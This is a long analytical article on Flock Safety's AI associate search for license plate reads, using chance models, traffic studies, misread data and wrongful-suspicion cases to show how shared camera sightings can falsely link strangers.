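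These are good results, but the researchers left out pairs with fewer than two meetings, and Gowalla users chose when to check in, often to share an outing with friends. A plate reader records everyone who drives past. I expect the same score to do worse on plate reads, though it is hard to say by how much without a test.

A more general version of the diversity formula has a setting, *q*, for how much repeated meetings in the same place count. At zero the formula counts places, and at one it is the formula above. Precision (the share of reported friendships that were real) was highest at 0.1, both on Gowalla and on a second network, Brightkite. So for these users the best measure was close to a count of different places that gave repeats a little weight. This is evidence against any rule that would accept three sightings at one camera.

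Applying the method to cameras instead of check-ins creates a new problem. People check in where they stop, so five check-ins usually mean five separate decisions to go somewhere, but the sightings at cameras B, C and D all come from one Saturday drive. A stranger who happened to take the same road that morning would pass all three cameras and get exactly the same scores as the partner. To avoid this, the software would have to treat a single trip as one meeting, or look for places where both cars stopped.

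The discount for crowded places can also mislead. If a camera covers the entrance to a lane with six houses, every shared sighting there counts heavily, so the neighbors will rank high on each other's lists. They probably recognize each other, but that is a weak association.

Decrypt's account of Flock's rule mentions neither correction.

### Cars that travel together

Computer scientists have separately studied how to find vehicles that move as a group. *Co-movement Pattern Mining from Videos* (2023) introduced a version for traffic cameras, in which vehicles form a group if they pass the same sequence of cameras at about the same times. Finding every such group in a city is very hard computationally because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. An associate search is much easier because it starts from one known car. The researchers built a video database with 1,169 cameras and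 compared the groups found from video with those found from GPS data. They were testing whether cameras can detect vehicles moving together, not whether the drivers had any connection.

Bei, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mining Platoon Patterns from Traffic Videos*, relaxed the definition to allow for missed sightings. If a truck hides a car from one camera, the older method may fail to detect the whole group. The new method allows sightings to be missing from a set number of cameras along the route.

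Their accuracy test used settings close to those reported for Flock. Two or more vehicles counted as a group if they passed at least three of the same cameras, within 60 seconds of each other at each one, and the method could skip up to three cameras in between. The test data, from traffic video of a mid-sized American city, covered 337 vehicles over about five minutes. Of the groups the method reported, 82.6% were correct, and it found 85.5% of the actual groups. The older definition was slightly more precise, at 86.1%, but found only 61.7% of the actual groups.

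Bei and colleagues tested whether a companion search could find groups of vehicles that met their own definition of companions. They identified these groups from the vehicles' annotated paths, and counted a reported group as correct if it overlapped one of them by more than 80% in both vehicles and time span. Two strangers who drove through the same three intersections in the same stream of traffic would therefore count as a correct result. The errors were mistakes in following vehicles from camera to camera. The search's 83% accuracy does not mean that 83% of the listed drivers were traveling together on purpose.

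The researchers also ran the method on the routes of 2,756 taxis in Singapore and 12,000 ride-hailing cars in Chengdu, but only to measure its speed. Taxis would be a useful test for false links, because many gather at the same airports and stations without their drivers planning to meet.

This research supports the claim that camera sightings can be used to find cars that took the same route at the same time, even when some sightings are missing. It doesn't establish that the drivers meant to travel together, and neither study compared its groups with real social ties. Bei and colleagues also used video tracks, which follow a vehicle by its appearance, so their figures don't apply directly to plate reads. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test on plate reads that checked the results against who knew whom.

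Such a test would also have to account for shared cars. If a teenager borrows a parent's car to meet a friend, the search may correctly find a social tie but attribute it to the parent.

### From acquaintance to crime

None of these studies tested whether people who turn up together commit crimes together. Pham and colleagues mention that their method could be used to find unknown members of a criminal gang or terrorist cell, but they tested it on friendships between Gowalla users. A suspect's sister, coworkers and tennis partner would be as likely to score high as an accomplice, and most people have many more innocent acquaintances than criminal ones.

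Drivers can also be involved in the same crime without knowing each other. In Langley's armored truck example, the robbers may never have met the driver of the truck they follow. Knowing that one vehicle was following the other is useful, but "associate" is the wrong word for that relationship.

In cases like this, much of the evidence comes from what police know besides the count. If cameras recorded a stolen car near three burglaries, each in the early hours, police have good reason to look closely at a second car recorded beside it on all three nights. They would have very little reason to do so if the second car had been recorded three times beside an ordinary commuter's car.

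The press reports on OS Investigate give no accuracy figure for the associate ranking, and it is unclear whether Flock has measured its accuracy. A useful figure would have to specify whether it measured shared camera sightings or whether the drivers knew each other. For example, a truthful report that 99% of the listed cars had passed the same cameras as the target's car would not show how many of their drivers had ever met the target.

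On a marketing page about vehicle recognition, Flock Safety writes that its software "supports human review and corroboration" and does not replace an investigator's judgment. Human review works well against misreads, because an officer can compare the plate in the photograph with the software's reading of it. It helps less against false links, because the photographs of the commuter's car would show the correct plate, place and time three days in a row. To learn that the driver was a stranger, the officer would have to check where both cars went on other days, or go and ask the people involved.

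## How many strangers would such a rule list?

On a busy commuter road, the rule Decrypt reported could fill nearly all 20 places on an associate list with strangers. In the model below, about 50 strangers reach the minimum of three co-occurrences with a driver who commutes past one camera for a month. The model uses assumed numbers to illustrate the rule and does not estimate what OS Investigate does in practice. The result depends heavily on the settings. With one working week of records instead of four, only about one stranger qualifies.

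### A simple chance model

Suppose the target vehicle and a stranger's vehicle both pass one camera on each of 20 workdays, at 7:45 on average. Their times vary independently of each other, each with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so about two thirds of each driver's passes fall within 10 minutes of 7:45. Suppose also that the tool counts a co-occurrence whenever another vehicle passes within two minutes of the target, and lists any plate with three or more.

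The gap between the two cars on a given day is the difference between two independent normal variables, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 minutes. The chance that the gap is at most two minutes in either direction is:

*p* = 2Φ(2/14.1) − 1 = 0.112

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The stranger therefore co-occurs with the target on about 11% of days, or 2.2 days out of 20 on average.

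The number of co-occurrences follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 20. This gives:

- no co-occurrences: 0.092
- one: 0.233
- two: 0.281

These probabilities add up to 0.606, so a stranger with the same commute has about a 39.4% chance of three or more shared sightings, enough to be listed as an "associate".

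Strangers who usually pass earlier or later are less likely to qualify. The chance falls to 25% for those whose average time is 10 minutes from the target's, 5% at 20 minutes and 0.2% at 30 minutes. If five regular commuters pass per minute, with average times spread evenly around the target's, their chances add up to about 50 strangers, or roughly ten minutes' worth of regular traffic.

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The middle columns are for a stranger with the same average time as the target.

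| Assumption changed | Daily chance of a co-occurrence | Chance of three or more | Strangers who qualify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 39% | 50 |
| Window of one minute either side | 5.6% | 10% | 11 |
| Window of ten seconds either side | 0.9% | 0.08% | 0.1 |
| Five workdays of records | 11% | 1.2% | 1 |
| Strangers drive on half the days | 5.6% | 10% | 11 |
| Standard deviation of 5 minutes for everyone | 22% | 86% | 69 |

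Halving the window removes more than three quarters of the strangers, because each of the three required co-occurrences becomes about half as likely. The length of the record matters even more. Flock's new default storage period of seven days includes five workdays, and three co-occurrences with a stranger at one camera are fairly unusual in that time.

### How regular are real drivers?

Five regular commuters a minute is realistic for a busy road. *Using automatic number plate recognition data* (McLeod, Cherrett and colleagues, 2017) covers 22 plate readers on and around the road between Dorchester and Weymouth in southern England over 210 weekdays. It counts a vehicle as regular at a camera if it passed in the morning peak on at least 30 of those days and its passing times had a standard deviation of no more than 10 minutes. About a fifth of the morning traffic was regular. The two busiest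 sites averaged 65 regular vehicles per quarter of an hour, with a high of 102, or about four to seven a minute.

Many cameras see less traffic than that. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that 293 plate readers in Oakland, California, made more than 638 million reads in 2025, or about 6,000 per reader per day. If a tenth of a day's reads came in the busiest hour and a fifth of those were of regular commuters, an average Oakland camera would see two regular commuters a minute in that hour. The model would then give about 20 strangers, which is still enough to fill the list.

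The model overstates how often strangers drive. Fewer than a quarter of the regular vehicles in Dorset passed on 100 or more of the 210 days. Clegg (2005) also found, in *An Empirical Study of Day-to-Day Variability in Driver Travel Behaviour*, that the individual vehicles in York's rush hour change greatly from day to day. If the strangers drive on only half of the target's days, the number who qualify falls from 50 to 11.

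But drivers also seem to be more punctual than the model assumes. About half of Dorset's regular vehicles had passing times with a standard deviation of 7 minutes or less. McLeod and colleagues cite an earlier survey of three roads in Southampton, where about half the vehicles seen one morning came back the next, and 62% of those passed within five minutes of their previous time. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, only 28% would be expected to pass that close to their previous time, and with one of 5 minutes, 52% would.

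With both corrections, half attendance and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the rule would list about 25 strangers. The Dorset figures aren't enough to determine the number for an American city. The researchers there chose the 10-minute limit themselves, and raising it to 15 minutes roughly doubled the number of regular vehicles. Still, the model's conclusion doesn't seem to depend on unrealistic assumptions about commuters.

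### When strangers' times are linked

The model treats each driver's time as independent of everyone else's, but in real traffic the same delay often affects many drivers. When there were roadworks just upstream of one of the Dorset cameras on July 23, 2013, 74 of the 111 regular vehicles that passed it were at least a minute late, and 24 were more than ten minutes late. Cars that are late for the same reason tend to stay near each other. If shared conditions caused half the variance in each driver's time, the chance of three or more co-occurrences with a stranger would rise from 39% to 64%.

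Traffic lights have a similar effect over shorter distances. Cars that leave a light together often pass the next few cameras together. If the tool counts each camera separately, a stranger can have three co-occurrences with the driver in one drive.

In the Dorset data, northbound traffic at one site averaged 1,427 vehicles an hour between 7 and 8 in the morning, or about 95 in any four minutes. Around a third of the northbound vehicles at another site also passed the first site on the same morning. If a third of the 95 vehicles stayed within two minutes of the target past three cameras, about 30 strangers would qualify in one trip, even if no one had a regular commute.

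Regular commuters can also pass several cameras. About a fifth of the Dorset vehicles that McLeod and colleagues classified as regular over four months were regular at three or more cameras. If the target and a stranger share a route with three cameras, one morning when they pass the cameras at about the same time may be enough for the rule to list the stranger. The chance of at least one such morning in 20 is 91%.

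Lawlor, Sider and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in *Detecting Convoys Using License Plate Recognition Data*. In dense traffic, unrelated vehicles can stay close together for a long distance, so a fixed limit on time or distance is a poor way to define a convoy. The paper instead defines a convoy by comparison with normal traffic on the same roads.

Dependence can also reduce the number of false links. Two people who work alternate shifts at the same factory may pass the same camera for years without co-occurring. But on a commuter road in the morning, most of the dependence probably adds false links.

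### How much of the list would be real?

The answer depends on the base rate, the share of all vehicle pairs whose drivers really are connected. If five regular commuters pass each minute, 600 pass during a two-hour morning peak. Suppose just one other car belongs to a real companion of the target's driver, and the companion travels with the target on a random half of workdays. Before anyone looks at the sightings, the odds that a given car is the companion's are about 1 to 600.

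The companion almost certainly reaches three co-occurrences, but so do about 50 strangers. Without a cap, the companion would be one of about 51 cars on the list, or 2%. With the cap of 20 and a ranking by count, the companion would almost always make the list, as one of 20 cars, or 5%.

That 5% makes the ranking look worse than it is, because the companion would usually be at the top. In this model, the companion averages ten co-occurrences, and fewer than one search in 500 would produce a stranger with ten or more. The next table shows how quickly the evidence improves as the count rises.

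| Co-occurrences in 20 days | Strangers expected with this count | Chance that the companion has this count | Chance that a car with this count is the companion's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 31 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 0.28 | 7% | 21% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 12% | 69% |
| 9 | 0.008 | 16% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 18% | 99% |

The last column compares the two before it. For example, an average of 0.07 cars with seven co-occurrences belong to the companion and 0.28 belong to strangers, so about a fifth of the cars with that count are the companion's.

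An officer who looked only at cars with nine or more co-occurrences would find the companion in about 75% of searches and hardly ever see a stranger. The bottom of the list is weaker because about 19 strangers have four or more co-occurrences, just enough to fill the remaining places.

Ranking helps much less with someone who rarely travels with the target. A burglar's accomplice who drives along on three mornings a month would have about the same count as each of 31 strangers. Cars with four or more shared sightings would rank higher and would often fill the list. The rule is best at finding people who see the target's driver constantly, such as a spouse, but police could probably identify them without it.

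Ranking also produces a top associate whether or not a real one exists. Even if the target's driver always travels alone, there is about a 79% chance that some stranger has six or more co-occurrences. An officer who didn't know how many co-occurrences chance alone produces on that road might find six shared mornings in a month striking.

If software applied the rule to every pair among the 600 regular commuters, instead of starting from one target, it would check 179,700 pairs and link about 14,000 of them by chance.

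### What a score or a traffic discount would change

If the 0.75 confidence score is the share of the target's reads at which the other car also appeared, a car would need 15 co-occurrences in 20 days to be listed. Practically no stranger would reach that by chance, but the companion who travels with the target on half the days would reach it only 2% of the time, so the list would usually be empty.

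If the rule uses the share of the other car's own reads that fall near the target, daily commuters would again need 15 out of 20. But a car that passed the camera only four times in the month would need just three, and if it tended to pass at the target's usual time, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of qualifying. Such occasional visitors are common. In Dorset, 27% of the plates at an average site passed between two and five times in 210 days. This version of the rule would exclude most commuters but still list some drivers who rarely passed the camera.

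The most useful score would be a tested probability that the drivers are connected. At least three quarters of the listed cars would then be real associates, and the minimum in the example would rise from three co-occurrences to nine. But Flock would first have to test the score on drivers whose relationships it already knew.

A discount for busy roads would not change the ranking when all the sightings come from one camera, because every car there would get the same discount. The discount helps only when the tool compares sightings from different places.

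To shorten the list at a single busy camera, the tool would need a minimum number of shared sightings that rises with traffic, because the expected number of strangers is proportional to the number of regular commuters. On a country road with one regular commuter every ten minutes, a minimum of three would list about one stranger a month, which is reasonable. With five commuters a minute, the minimum would have to be seven to keep the expected number below one.

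### Errors in the records

The calculations so far assume that every plate read is correct. According to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, Flock has put its accuracy at 93% to 99% at different times. McLeod and colleagues cite reviews that found plate readers in general typically succeed 85% to 95% of the time.

The Roseville Police Department in California has published a much worse error rate, but for alerts rather than for all plates read. It checked 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles and found that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads. Wanted cars are rare, so even a low misread rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose 100,000 cars pass, ten of them are wanted, and the software misreads 4% of the plates. If 25 of those 4,000 misreads match a plate on the wanted list, police get 25 false alerts and about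 ten correct ones. The department says that no misread led to a stop or arrest.

In an associate search, random misreads mostly hide real links, because the software records a co-occurrence only if it reads both plates correctly. If a companion passed the camera with the target exactly three times and the software reads 93% of plates correctly, the chance that it records all three co-occurrences is 0.93⁶, or 65%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 94%.

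Random misreads rarely create false links, because the software would have to produce the same wrong plate three times near the same target. When McLeod and colleagues looked for regular vehicles, they didn't filter out low-confidence reads, because a spurious plate would typically appear only once. A strict filter can also discard good data. In another part of their analysis, requiring 90% confidence removed about a quarter of the reads, many of them probably correct.

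Repeated errors are more dangerous. If dirt or an unusual typeface makes a camera read a 2 as a 7, it may do so every time the car passes. CBS News describes a lawsuit in Española, New Mexico, over a plate reader that misread a final 2 as a 7. In an associate search, an error like this could put a real companion's sightings under the plate of someone who has never been on that road. The minimum of three doesn't prevent this, because the camera can make the same mistake three times.

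Criminals can cause the same problem deliberately. A cloned plate is a copy of another car's plate, often one of the same make and color, and a swapped plate is a real one moved from another vehicle. In both cases the software reads the characters correctly, but police get the wrong owner. A check for impossible journeys, such as the same plate appearing at two cameras 40 miles apart within ten minutes, would catch some clones but not one whose original stays in a garage.

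Even when the plate belongs to the car, the registered owner may not be the driver. McLeod and colleagues list rental cars, cars that family members or employees share, and friends who take turns driving each other. Sharing rides also hides real associates, because two people in one car produce only one plate read. The list could therefore include a stranger in the car behind but miss a colleague who rides with the target every day.

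Ownership records also go out of date when people sell cars or move. There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for matching a plate to its current owner, but Los Angeles offers a related example. 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people* covers an inspector general's review of two months in 2025, when the police department's cameras made more than 210.5 million reads. Officers recorded 161 alerts in which the plate matched correctly but the car turned out not to be stolen, errors that a more accurate camera would not have prevented.

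### Shuffling the days

An analyst can check whether two cars co-occur more often than their drivers' habits would produce by chance. One way is to keep each driver's recorded times but shuffle the days for one of them, so that the stranger's Monday time might be paired with the target's Thursday time. This preserves when each person usually drives but removes any coordination between them. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often the shuffled records contain at least as many co-occurrences as the real ones.

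Here is an invented week in which a partner follows the target's car:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 7:40 | 7:48 | 7:33 | 7:52 | 7:44 |
| Partner | 7:41 | 7:49 | 7:34 | 7:53 | 7:45 |

The cars co-occur on all five days. Of the 120 ways to arrange the partner's times over the week, only the real one gives five co-occurrences, so a random arrangement has a 1 in 120 (0.8%) chance of producing this result. The partner's times follow the target's from day to day, as expected if the two were traveling together.

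Now suppose the target always passes between 7:40 and 7:41, and a neighbor always passes between 7:41 and 7:42. They also co-occur five times out of five, but they do in all 120 shuffled versions too. The neighbor's count is the same as the partner's, but it gives no evidence of coordination. It doesn't rule coordination out either, because a partner who followed the target at exactly the same minute every day would get the same result.

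If both drivers leave later on Fridays because of school hours, the analyst should shuffle Fridays only with other Fridays. Shared delays are harder to handle. Roadworks like those in Dorset would make two strangers late on the same day, and shuffling would break up that pattern, so their real records would look coordinated by comparison. The analyst could check how late the other regular cars were that day.

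*Quantifying the association between discrete event time series* (Galbraith, Smyth and Stern, 2020) introduces a related test for records of activity on digital devices. When an examiner has only one pair of records, the test resamples them to simulate what unrelated records would look like. It then gives a coincidental match probability, the chance that records from different sources would look at least as similar as the observed pair. CSAFE, a research center for forensic statistics, says in its summary of the paper (2020) that the method needs more extensive testing before forensic examiners use it.

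### The likelihood ratio

A low probability of coincidence is not the same as a high probability that two drivers are connected. If 600 strangers each have a 1% chance of producing a striking result, about six of them will. Forensic statisticians deal with this by comparing two explanations. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. It combines with the base rate as follows:

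odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

In the earlier example, the probability of seven co-occurrences is 0.074 for the companion's car and 0.00047 for the car of a commuter picked at random from the 600. Seven co-occurrences are therefore about 157 times as likely for the companion's car, but the odds that a car was the companion's were only 1 to 600 before counting them. They raise those odds to about 1 to 4, which is the 21% in the table. If police already had good reason to suspect the car, say odds of 1 to 2, the same seven sightings would raise the probability to almost 99%.

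Galbraith, Smyth and Stern (2020), in *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of Geolocated Event Data*, used the likelihood ratio to assess whether one person had produced two sets of location records. Their data were public Twitter messages from Orange County, California, and from Manhattan. The ratio's denominator accounted for how common each location was in the population, so popular places counted for less.

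Galbraith's *Statistical Methods for the Forensic Analysis of User-Event Data* (2020), the slides from a doctoral defense, gives the error rates. In Orange County, the ratio favored a single source for 38% of the pairs that came from one account and 3.8% of those that didn't. In Manhattan, the figures were 28.5% and 8.9%. A positive result therefore multiplied the odds by about ten in Orange County and about three in Manhattan. Even a tenfold increase would raise odds of 1 to 600 to only 1 to 60.

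These tests concerned one person's locations in two different months, not two people traveling together, so their error rates don't apply to associate searches. The method can still be used for those searches, and Lawlor and colleagues had already built a version for plate readers. Their software compares the possibility that one car is following another with the possibility that each is traveling independently. It uses past traffic to estimate how often cars go from each camera to the next and how long they take, and it updates the ratio with every new read. On a highway between exits, almost every car goes on to the next camera, so sharing that route adds little evidence. If both cars leave at an exit that few others take, the ratio rises.

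Researchers tested two ways of detecting convoys on a simulated stretch of highway in Montreal with 75 plate readers, using 1,000 convoys and 1,000 independent pairs. The likelihood ratio found 93% of the convoys and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the independent pairs. Simply counting shared sightings, with a low minimum for a match, found a similar share of the convoys but wrongly flagged nearly 20% of the independent pairs. At those rates, if a target came near 1,000 unrelated cars, the likelihood ratio would produce about three false links and simple counting almost 200.

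The simulation favored the method because Lawlor and colleagues generated these convoys with the same model that the software used to look for them, and assumed that cameras never miss or misread a plate. The software declared a convoy once the ratio reached about 90. That is strong evidence for a pair police already suspect, but if the starting odds are 1 to 600, it gives only a 13% chance that the convoy is real.

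Plate reads already contain most of the data these tests need. A police department with a few weeks of records could shuffle the days, or measure how often unrelated cars follow the same route. The numerator of the likelihood ratio would be harder to estimate, because it requires examples of drivers who really were traveling together. Keeping only five workdays of records removes most chance associates from a simple count, but it also limits the shuffle test, because a shuffle of five days can never give a result rarer than 1 in 120. On a road with 600 regular commuters, about five strangers could reach that level by luck.

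## How can a listed vehicle lead to guilt by association?

A listed vehicle can make its owner a suspect if an investigator accepts a series of assumptions that each sound reasonable alone. OS Investigate has not led police to the wrong person in any known case. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), a running list of plate reader errors, has 36 entries, and none mentions the tool. This is only mildly reassuring, because few agencies are testing the tool and the people affected might never learn how police got their names. But investigators have drawn similar conclusions from other location data, and some of those cases are well documented.

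### From a plate to a suspect

Suppose police suspect the driver of a blue hatchback of several burglaries. An associate search lists a green station wagon that passed the same camera as the hatchback on several mornings, and the wagon's owner, a dentist, is identified from a database. To treat the dentist as a possible burglar, an officer has to assume six things. The table gives an invented probability for each assumption, given that all the assumptions above it are true.

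| Assumption | Probability | Probability that everything so far is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hatchback's driver committed the burglaries | 70% | 70% |
| The wagon really passed the camera near the hatchback | 97% | 68% |
| The dentist still owns the wagon | 95% | 65% |
| The dentist was driving it | 80% | 52% |
| The dentist knows the hatchback's driver | 30% | 15% |
| The dentist took part in the burglaries | 10% | 1.5% |

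The chance that the dentist is a burglar by this route is about 1 in 65. Even the 30% is a high estimate, because the chance model for a busy commuter road gave only 21% for seven shared mornings in a month.

Even cameras that read every plate correctly would raise the final figure only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Most of the doubt comes from the last two assumptions, and a photo of the back of a car shows very little about either.

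The circumstances of the sightings matter much more. If cameras had recorded the wagon right behind the hatchback on three burglary nights, an officer might reasonably raise the last two probabilities to 90% and 50%. The final figure would then be 23%, about 15 times as high. That would be a good reason to investigate the dentist, who would still probably be innocent. A plain count of shared sightings would give the wagon the same label in both cases.

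The label "associate" is a problem because police already use "known associate" for someone they have connected to a suspect. A detective who writes that the dentist is "an associate of the burglary suspect" has moved from the second assumption to the fifth without any new evidence, and a colleague who reads the note may take the last step on their own. The detective could instead write that "the dentist's car passed one camera within two minutes of the suspect's on seven mornings", which is clumsier but lets the colleague judge how strong the evidence is.

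The note may also outlast the investigation. The background check that WIRED found in OS Investigate shows whether a person has been listed as a suspect before. If the detective lists the dentist as a suspect, the next officer to run a check will see what looks like a separate reason for suspicion, although it is based on the same few mornings of sightings at one camera.

The dentist could suffer from this without being arrested. According to the ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), police often investigate people they never charge and store sensitive information about them and their families, neighbors, coworkers and friends. If that information gets out, it can ruin someone's reputation.

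### The cyclist who passed three times

In March 2019, someone burgled a house in Gainesville, Florida. Police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to hand over location data for the devices near a place during a set period. One device belonged to Zachary McCoy, who used an app to record his bike rides. He had passed the house three times within an hour, according to Engadget's *Google location data led police to investigate an innocent cyclist* (2020).

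Google at first gave police the data without names. Sophos' *Google data puts innocent man at the scene of a crime* recounts that McCoy learned of the investigation when Google's legal support team emailed him the following January, and that the authorities withdrew the warrant after his lawyer challenged it. More of the same data helped clear him. It showed that he had been riding past the house for months, BGR reported.

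Flock also reportedly requires at least three passes before it lists a vehicle as an associate. In both McCoy's case and the commuter's, a routine can look like a plan to someone who sees only part of it. Police in Gainesville started from a crime and a place, and they needed a court order to get even the data without names. An associate search instead starts from a vehicle, and the officer may be able to get the owners' names in the same session.

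McCoy's case also complicates the argument for deleting plate reads quickly. A seven-day retention limit would have deleted the months of rides that made his three passes look ordinary.

### The driver who was "a lock"

In September 2025, police sergeant Jamie Milliman came to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver and accused her of stealing a package worth $25 or less from a porch in Bow Mar, a neighboring town. Flock cameras had recorded her truck in Bow Mar between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. on the day of the theft. The Colorado Sun (2025) obtained doorbell footage in which Milliman calls the case "a lock" and says there is "no doubt".

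He added that Elser had driven to Bow Mar about 20 times in the past month. But the town is only about 50 feet from her home, so frequent trips there were hardly surprising.

Elser had been at a tailor's more than a quarter of a mile from the porch. She gathered her phone's location history, her truck's dashboard videos and GPS records, and surveillance images from the tailor. Milliman had told her to bring her evidence to court. In a later call he yelled at her when she said she could prove her innocence, according to 404 Media's *Cop Used Flock to Wrongfully Accuse a Woman*. The Colorado Sun reported that the police chief voided the summons more than two weeks after the visit and that the town said Milliman would face discipline. In October 2026 Elser sued Flock, Milliman, the chief and both towns, alleging negligence, invasion of privacy and unlawful search, according to ABC News' *Woman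 sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026).

The plate reads were correct, Elser owned the truck, and she was driving it. The same facts in the dentist's case would make the second, third and fourth assumptions certain. Milliman then wrongly inferred from her presence in the town and a doorbell video that she had committed a theft. Elser told the Sun that the video shows the thief running away without getting into a truck.

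Elser's case differs from an associate search because the cameras linked her to a place, not to another driver, and because Milliman seems to have reached his conclusion without any AI ranking. Someone on an associate list could find an accusation harder to answer. Elser could prove that she was somewhere else, but the dentist's phone would only confirm that the wagon was where the cameras recorded it, and no location record can prove that two people have never met.

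### The journalist with the top score

Ahmad Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a slide presentation from 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, describes how analysts searched the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for people who traveled and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. Among the phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Zaidan. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda.

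Zaidan "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides and found no evidence in them for the label. The Committee to Protect Journalists, CPJ (2015), said the information appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources. An associate search could cast similar suspicion on a defense lawyer or a drug counselor, who may regularly drive to the same places as people under investigation.

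The Intercept points out that Zaidan already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so he was probably a suspect before SKYNET analyzed his phone data. SKYNET's analysts also started with seven known couriers' phones and looked for similar behavior, while an associate search looks for vehicles near one target. The NSA's CO-TRAVELER tools, which searched for phones that crossed paths with a target's, are closer to an associate search.

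SKYNET still shows how a low error rate can produce many false alarms. In the best test on the slides, the software wrongly flagged only 0.008% of ordinary phones, at a setting that missed half the couriers. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 4,400 of 55 million phones.

The analysts were encouraged that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 phones with the highest scores. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone on average, so the software was clearly doing better than chance. But this measured agreement with earlier suspicions, which may have been mistaken. Police could make the same error by judging an associate ranking on how many of the listed owners have arrest records. In a heavily policed neighborhood, a random list of drivers might also include many people with records.

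### Ranked lists and leading questions

A ranking affects how people, even experts, judge the items on it. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) studied 23 fingerprint examiners, who compared prints from crime scenes with lists of candidates that a computer had ranked by similarity. The researchers varied the position of the true match and slipped the altered lists into the examiners' ordinary casework. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

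Those examiners could see both fingerprints, but an officer with an associate list has photographs of cars, which don't show whether the drivers know each other. The officer may therefore rely on the rank even more than the examiners did.

The wording of an officer's question can make this worse. Chad Marlow, an ACLU attorney, said the editable prompts let police "almost lead the AI in what it does", according to Engadget. If an officer asks "Who is helping this burglar?" instead of "Which cars passed near this hatchback?", the question calls for more than a count and assumes that the burglar has help. A model designed to be helpful may then name the best candidate it has without adding that the candidate is a poor one.

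Alex Marthews, national chair of Restore the Fourth, which campaigns against mass surveillance, told Kresak that police have not had in-depth training in how to question a language model's findings and probably won't take long to think them through. He also fears that a model could invent a suspect. But an associate list can mislead even if every sighting on it is real.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice over other evidence or one's own judgment. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, six written cases and a language model's advice on each. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning,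 compared with 85% for the group with sound advice.

Part of that gap may be the benefit of good advice, since every group received advice of some kind. Physicians working through written cases also differ greatly from detectives on a live investigation, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which police officers judged associate lists. But it would be surprising if officers with less training and less time were not swayed by bad advice.

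### Who decides that someone is suspicious?

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told Kresak that OS Investigate goes from investigating suspicious people to "deciding who is suspicious". He had raised a similar objection to Flock's pattern searches a year earlier, in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025). There he objects to running everybody's movements through an algorithm to find people worth reporting, though he accepts that an officer who sees something suspicious on the street may react to it. He also asks whether anyone knows of a criminal movement pattern that wouldn't flag far more innocent people, and warns that software trained on past arrests could treat living in a poor neighborhood as suspicious in itself.

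The objection is most convincing for prompts that need no plate or name, where the officer supplies only a pattern. In an associate search, a person has already chosen the target, but the dentist comes to the detective's attention only because the software counted cars. Whether the software has decided anything by doing this depends on what the detective does next.

### Is it only a lead?

Supporters of such tools can reply that the output is a lead, not proof, and The Next Web, which is critical of OS Investigate, describes it the same way. Detectives have long tried to find out who a suspect spends time with, for example by watching a house or asking the neighbors. A plate read doesn't depend on anyone's motives, whereas an informant may have a reason to lie about who was in the car.

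A list can also help innocent people. If cameras recorded the dentist's wagon across town during two of the burglaries, the detective has a reason to stop suspecting the dentist. A driver who was behind the hatchback on the night of a burglary may be a useful witness.

*From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Flock's online collection of solved cases has more than 3,000 entries, including searches for missing people. CBS News' *Flock cameras lead Colorado police to wrong suspect* covers Elser's case along with several that Denver-area police credit to the cameras, including a drive-by shooting and a ring of vehicle thieves. These cases are good evidence that plate reads can help solve crimes. But we can't calculate a failure rate from a company's collection of successes, and it is unclear how many of them involved a search for companions.

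The comparison with traditional detective work also leaves out the difference in effort. Watching a suspect for a month takes many hours, so police have to save it for cases that deserve it. A detective who is watching may also see two people greet each other, argue or load a van together. An associate search takes seconds and can return 20 vehicles without anyone having seen such contact.

The reply works only if officers check a lead before acting on it, and their record is mixed. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which plate reader errors led police to stop or detain innocent people. In nearly two thirds of them, officers noticed the mistake only after pointing guns at someone. Misreads and other machine errors caused about a third of the mistakes. People made the rest, for example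 by entering the wrong plate or misunderstanding the data.

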